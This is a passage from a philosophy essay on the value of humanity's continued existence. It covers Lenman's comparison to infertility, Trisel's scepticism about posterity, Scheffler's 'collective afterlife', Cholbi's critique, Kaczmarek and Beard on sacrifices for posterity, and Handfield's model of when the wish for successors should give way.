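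Clifton's contrast between losing a utopia and losing a dystopia is harder for Frick to explain, since people in a dystopia could also reason, plan and calculate. Frick says we have reason to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", which gives the right answer about the dystopia. But humans with all their capacities exist in both futures, so most of the difference between the two losses must come from how well people live.

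## Why people living now may want successors

Lenman compares the dismay many people feel at the thought of imminent extinction to the disappointment of infertility. A couple who have always planned to have children learn that they can't. They are healthy, they have each other, and no child has lost anything, but they have lost one of their dearest hopes. Handfield explains that a generation would feel much the same on learning that it was the last. Many of the things people work for can succeed fully only if others carry them on, so the last generation would achieve less than it had expected.

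Lenman thinks the wish behind this disappointment is ordinary and can be central to a good life. People want successors who will think about them and their work after they die, and they have children partly to leave behind something they value. They can want these things without having a theory about where history is going. A woman who plants a walnut orchard at seventy hopes that somebody will pick the nuts, and that hope is enough reason for her to want people to exist in forty years.

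The wish has limits, which are also easiest to see with parents. Something has gone wrong with a couple who want a child so badly that they would have one whatever its life would be like. Similarly, a generation's wish for successors doesn't justify creating many people it knows will suffer. But any child might fall ill or be unhappy, and Lenman doesn't think that such ordinary risks always make it wrong to have one.

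So every generation has a reason not to be the last, unless its successors' prospects are very bad. But satisfying one generation's wish for successors only gives the next generation the same wish. These wishes therefore don't make a longer history impersonally better unless we count each generation's gain the way Handfield does.

These hopes also weaken as people look further into the future. Handfield remarks that if people abandoned philosophy shortly after his death, that would threaten his projects much more than Plato's. The woman with the orchard cares about the next few decades and perhaps centuries, but she has no obvious reason to prefer a human history of two million years to one of one million. This matters for the dispute with Parfit, because most of the people he had in mind would live too late to make any difference to people's projects today.

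### The wish to leave a trace

Trisel accepts Lenman's claim about the impersonal perspective but thinks people exaggerate how much they need successors. Trisel compares Lenman's reasons to those of Ernest Partridge, who argued that people have a basic need to care about things that will outlast them and that their lives would be empty and pointless without the idea of posterity.

People would obviously still have purposes if nobody were coming after them, so their lives would not be "pointless" in that sense. "Pointless" could also mean that our efforts would be futile because we could no longer achieve our aims. Trisel replies that this would be true of only a few goals. People graduate, marry, travel and write books within their own lifetimes, and human extinction might help someone who wants wild animals to flourish. Other good things in life, such as the company of friends, may have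 little to do with goals.

Lasting fame requires distant generations. William Faulkner said that a writer wants to leave "a scratch on that wall" of oblivion for somebody to see a hundred or a thousand years later. Trisel considers this hope unimportant, and also unrealistic because future readers will have limited time and too many books. Lasting a long time doesn't make a book important, though people tend to preserve books they already think important. Durability also shouldn't be a test of whether something is worth doing. If a girl is lying in pain at the bottom of a well, and her father learns that everyone will be dead in two weeks, he still has good reason to get her out.

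Trisel then asks what people really want from their successors. Trisel imagines future people who despise our art and philosophy, destroy all of it and pretend we never existed, but who flourish because of medicines we invented. Trisel suspects we would no longer care how long such people lasted, which would suggest that we mainly want our successors to think us important.

That conclusion seems hasty. Parents usually still want their children to do well even if they turn out ungrateful, and many medical researchers would be glad to know that their drug was saving lives in a country where no one remembered who discovered it.

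Trisel has a better argument about researchers who die before finishing a vaccine. If there are no future people, nobody will need the vaccine, so the researchers can't regret its absence for the patients' sake. They lose only the chance for their work to have done some good. Trisel thinks it odd and self-serving to want people to exist so that we can help them, when so many existing people need help. But a reason can be good without being altruistic, and wanting one's work to achieve something isn't the same as wanting to be famous. Trisel's case is strong against Faulkner's ambition but weaker against Lenman, whose examples include children and unfinished work.

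### Scheffler's two scenarios

Trisel assumes that goals we can achieve in our lifetimes would be worth as much to us if nobody came after us. Samuel Scheffler questions this in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). The title refers to what he calls the *collective afterlife*, the continued existence of other people after one's own death.

In Scheffler's first thought experiment, you will live out your natural life, but you know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after you die. He expects that you would still be dismayed, and that many of your present activities would seem less worth doing.

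The doomsday scenario kills everyone you love, so grief for them could explain the reaction. Scheffler's second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes that explanation because no one has to die early. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of Scheffler's book, describes a world in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years. This is close to the case of the contented last generation, except that nobody has chosen it.

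Scheffler infers that if we lost confidence in the collective afterlife, many things "would come to matter to us less" (quoted in Cholbi 2015, *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*). We would see less reason to engage with them, care less about them, and be less convinced of their worth. This is obvious for some projects, such as seeking a cure for diabetes or designing better cities, which are examples from a column about Scheffler in The JC. But Scheffler thinks the effect would reach almost everything we do. As Altshuler (2020) puts it in *The Significance of Future Generations*, the value of an everyday project often depends on the generations that will replace us as well as on what the project is about.

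Scheffler also concludes that our selfishness has limits. We all know that we will die, yet we go on valuing things. If learning that humanity was about to disappear would make valuing things much harder, then in one respect the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own.

All this depends on predictions about how people would react. Scheffler has put the question to many audiences, and the JC column treats their responses as empirical support. The responses suggest that his reaction is common, but what people in a lecture hall say they would feel is weak evidence of how they would live after twenty years of getting used to the idea.

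Caring about humanity's future is also different from needing that future for one's own life to have value. Suppose extinction comes without warning, and people work happily until the end. They never lose confidence in the future, so if their lives were worth less than they believed, the missing future itself must be the reason. Handfield notes that his own use of Scheffler depends on the assumption that what matters is having a future, not merely believing in one. Scheffler can fairly say that the prospect of extinction would distress people only because extinction already mattered to them. That shows that they care about what happens after their deaths, but it doesn't show that extinction would make a string quartet they had already played worth less.

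*On value dependence and meliorative projects* (2021) raises a related objection by comparing humanity to a dying individual. Someone with a few months to live can still find a great deal of value in them, so it's unclear why a whole species should be different. One answer is that the dying person can normally count on other people living on after her, which the last generation can't. But this wouldn't explain why she still enjoys music or her friends' conversation, since neither seems to depend on what happens in the next century.

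The objection does little to weaken the claim that many things would matter less without a human future. It is a more serious problem for Scheffler's stronger claim, which Handfield quotes, that we would then lose our secure hold on "the very idea that things matter".

The stronger statement is also hard to reconcile with the fact that humanity will end anyway. Handfield reports that some of Scheffler's comments suggest we need an infinite number of descendants to carry on our projects. If so, every generation is already in the position of the last one, however late extinction comes. The date then wouldn't matter, though not for Lenman's reasons. Handfield thinks Scheffler's view doesn't need anything so extreme. He follows Antti Kauppinen in assuming that our projects have to continue for a substantial but finite time after our deaths, which gives each generation a reason to want successors,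 but not to want them forever.

### Love, interest, valuation and reciprocity

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, divides our reasons for wanting humanity to continue into four kinds. We have reasons of love because we care about humanity itself and don't want to lose it. Reasons of interest come from the dependence he had already described. If our activities are worth less without future people, we have a stake in their existence. We have reasons of valuation because we want the particular things we value, such as a musical tradition or a branch of science, to last, and they can't last without people. We have reasons of reciprocity because future people depend on us for the conditions they will live in, and we depend on them for part of the value of our own lives.

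All four start from attachments people already have, as Lenman's reasons do. For example, anyone who wants successors to take up her work has what Scheffler would call a reason of valuation. Scheffler lists "On Becoming Extinct" in the book's bibliography, and Handfield says that Scheffler later made observations similar to Lenman's.

Scheffler goes further than Lenman in two ways. For Lenman, the last generation is like the childless couple, who have lost something important but have no reason to doubt that other things are worth doing. Scheffler thinks the loss would also affect projects that don't seem to be about the future. He also hopes that the chain of generations will continue indefinitely, in conditions that allow people to flourish, whereas a few more generations may be enough to satisfy a wish for someone to take up one's work.

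Neither difference commits Scheffler to saying that a longer history is impersonally better. His reasons of love begin with our attachment to humanity, which a visitor from another planet wouldn't share, so they differ from Frick's claim about final value, though the two may sound alike. Scheffler leaves some room for beneficence, the concern to do people good, but he thinks some of our strongest reasons come from our attachments.

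### Hoping for successors without these attachments

Scheffler thinks our reactions to his scenarios reveal four things about how we value. Cholbi argues that these reactions are poor evidence for any of the four, because people who valued things quite differently would have at least as much reason to hope that humanity survives.

Scheffler's first claim is that we care about more than our own experiences, since we care about extinction even though we won't be there to experience it. Cholbi answers that we might care about what the last people will experience. They will watch their projects fail and their friends die, and imagining ourselves in their place is distressing.

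The second is that we don't calculate consequences. Extinction would end torture as well as joy, but hardly anyone reacts to the news by working out whether that would be better on balance. Cholbi grants that this may be true of our first reaction. But if we had to decide what to do about a shrinking population on a ruined planet, we would have to ask how well any new people would live and whether preserving our values was worth their misery.

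Scheffler also sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting to preserve it. Cholbi's counterexample is childhood, which may be a valuable stage of life even though it would be a mistake to want to remain a child. He finds it more plausible that anyone who wants to preserve a thing must value it, but people can want to preserve something simply because they think the world will be better with more of it.

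The last claim concerns our personal relationship with the future. If people who share our values live after us, Scheffler writes, the future is "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Cholbi thinks this idea appeals mainly to people who see their lives as stories and want someone to finish them. He contrasts them with people Galen Strawson calls episodic, who have little sense of themselves as existing in the past or future. An episodic person has no life story for later generations to finish, but she can still hope that humanity lasts because more time allows more good things to happen. Cholbi finds this hope less egoistic than Scheffler's.

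In a footnote, Cholbi extends his criticism to Lenman, but it has less force against him. The episodic person's hope makes sense only if a longer history contains more value, and Lenman denies that extra good lives make a history better. Sympathy for the last generation doesn't help either, since there will be a last generation whenever extinction happens. Cholbi shows that a person without Scheffler's attachments can consistently want humanity to survive, but someone who accepts neutrality about extra lives will still need a reason to think a longer history is better.

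### Sacrifices made for posterity

The reasons so far have all belonged to people who want others to follow them. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard give a reason that concerns past generations. They argue that even if everyone alive agreed to have no more children, this would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity", because their sacrifices would become less worthwhile.

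Kaczmarek and Beard support this with a story about a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, although he has no duty to and it will shorten his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael. On what Kaczmarek and Beard call the Unfinished Business Account, Jeff wronged him because Michael made a great sacrifice, reasonably believing it would allow Jeff to achieve a greater good, and Jeff failed to promote that good.

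In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objects that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that existence can benefit people and that such benefits matter. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, also discuss her example of someone who gives the neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, but the neighbours renovate their kitchen instead. Finneron-Burns thinks this betrays no trust, because the neighbours never agreed to anything, and we can't have made an agreement with our ancestors either.

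Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray a kind of trust, though perhaps with adequate justification. A benefactor trusts people to respond to the reasons her sacrifice gives them, and this trust doesn't require an agreement. These reasons have limits, and nobody has to accept a greater sacrifice than the original one. On what counts as realising the benefits, they see no need for a point at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile, because it can always become more worthwhile.

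On the second objection, they admit assuming that existence can benefit people, in the sense they borrowed earlier from Parfit. They point out that many of us are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who helped avert a nuclear war, even though we might never have been born without him and so can't be better off than we would otherwise have been. They attribute the complaint only to those who made the sacrifices, and they don't assume that we have a moral reason to create happy people.

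This makes the argument compatible with neutrality about extra lives, though someone who accepts neutrality would have to explain how lives that don't improve the world can make a sacrifice more worthwhile. The liver case also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Jeff wastes the gift almost at once, whereas people who died fighting a war three centuries ago may have been thinking of their grandchildren, who benefited long ago. It is hard to believe that ending humanity now would wrong those who died in the way Jeff wronged Michael.

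Still, if the argument works at all, Lenman has to account for the fact that those who made the sacrifices exist in both the shorter and the longer history, and their efforts achieve more in the longer one. An impartial observer might count that in favour of the longer history. But Kaczmarek and Beard are chiefly concerned with when people wrong one another, and nobody would have betrayed the dead if an unstoppable asteroid ended history early.

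### When the wish should give way

Handfield thinks the harm to the final generations is the most powerful reason we have to prolong the species. He calls such reasons partial because they have special force for the people whose projects are at stake. They also depend on a real connection between generations. We would not benefit if unrelated aliens happened to produce the science and music that we hope our descendants will produce.

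Handfield's model of shared goods shows how the wish for successors can conflict with their welfare. Suppose a generation has 8 units of well-being from its own lives and will gain another 2 if a new generation continues its projects, but conditions have become so bad that the new generation would be at −20. Having successors would be better for the present generation but worse impartially. Handfield adds that if creating such lives also harms the people who live them, we would be harming innocent people to save our own projects. That may be impermissible, in which case extinction would be compulsory.

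Conversely, we might prefer to have no successors even though impartially it would be better if they existed. For example, our descendants might be happy but vicious, destroy the art we left them and disgrace everything we had tried to build. Handfield thinks this conflict is less likely, since people with such alien values would hardly be carrying on our culture at all.

Lenman's comparison with parents gives the right answer in the first case, but a generation may find it harder to act on that answer than a couple would. People might flourish after a few bad centuries, so there would usually be room for hope. Each couple would also be deciding for itself whether to have a child, and many would badly want one. Handfield expects that people in this position may be unwilling to see that humanity would be better off extinct, and that it "may require great moral courage" to recognise when the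 time has come.
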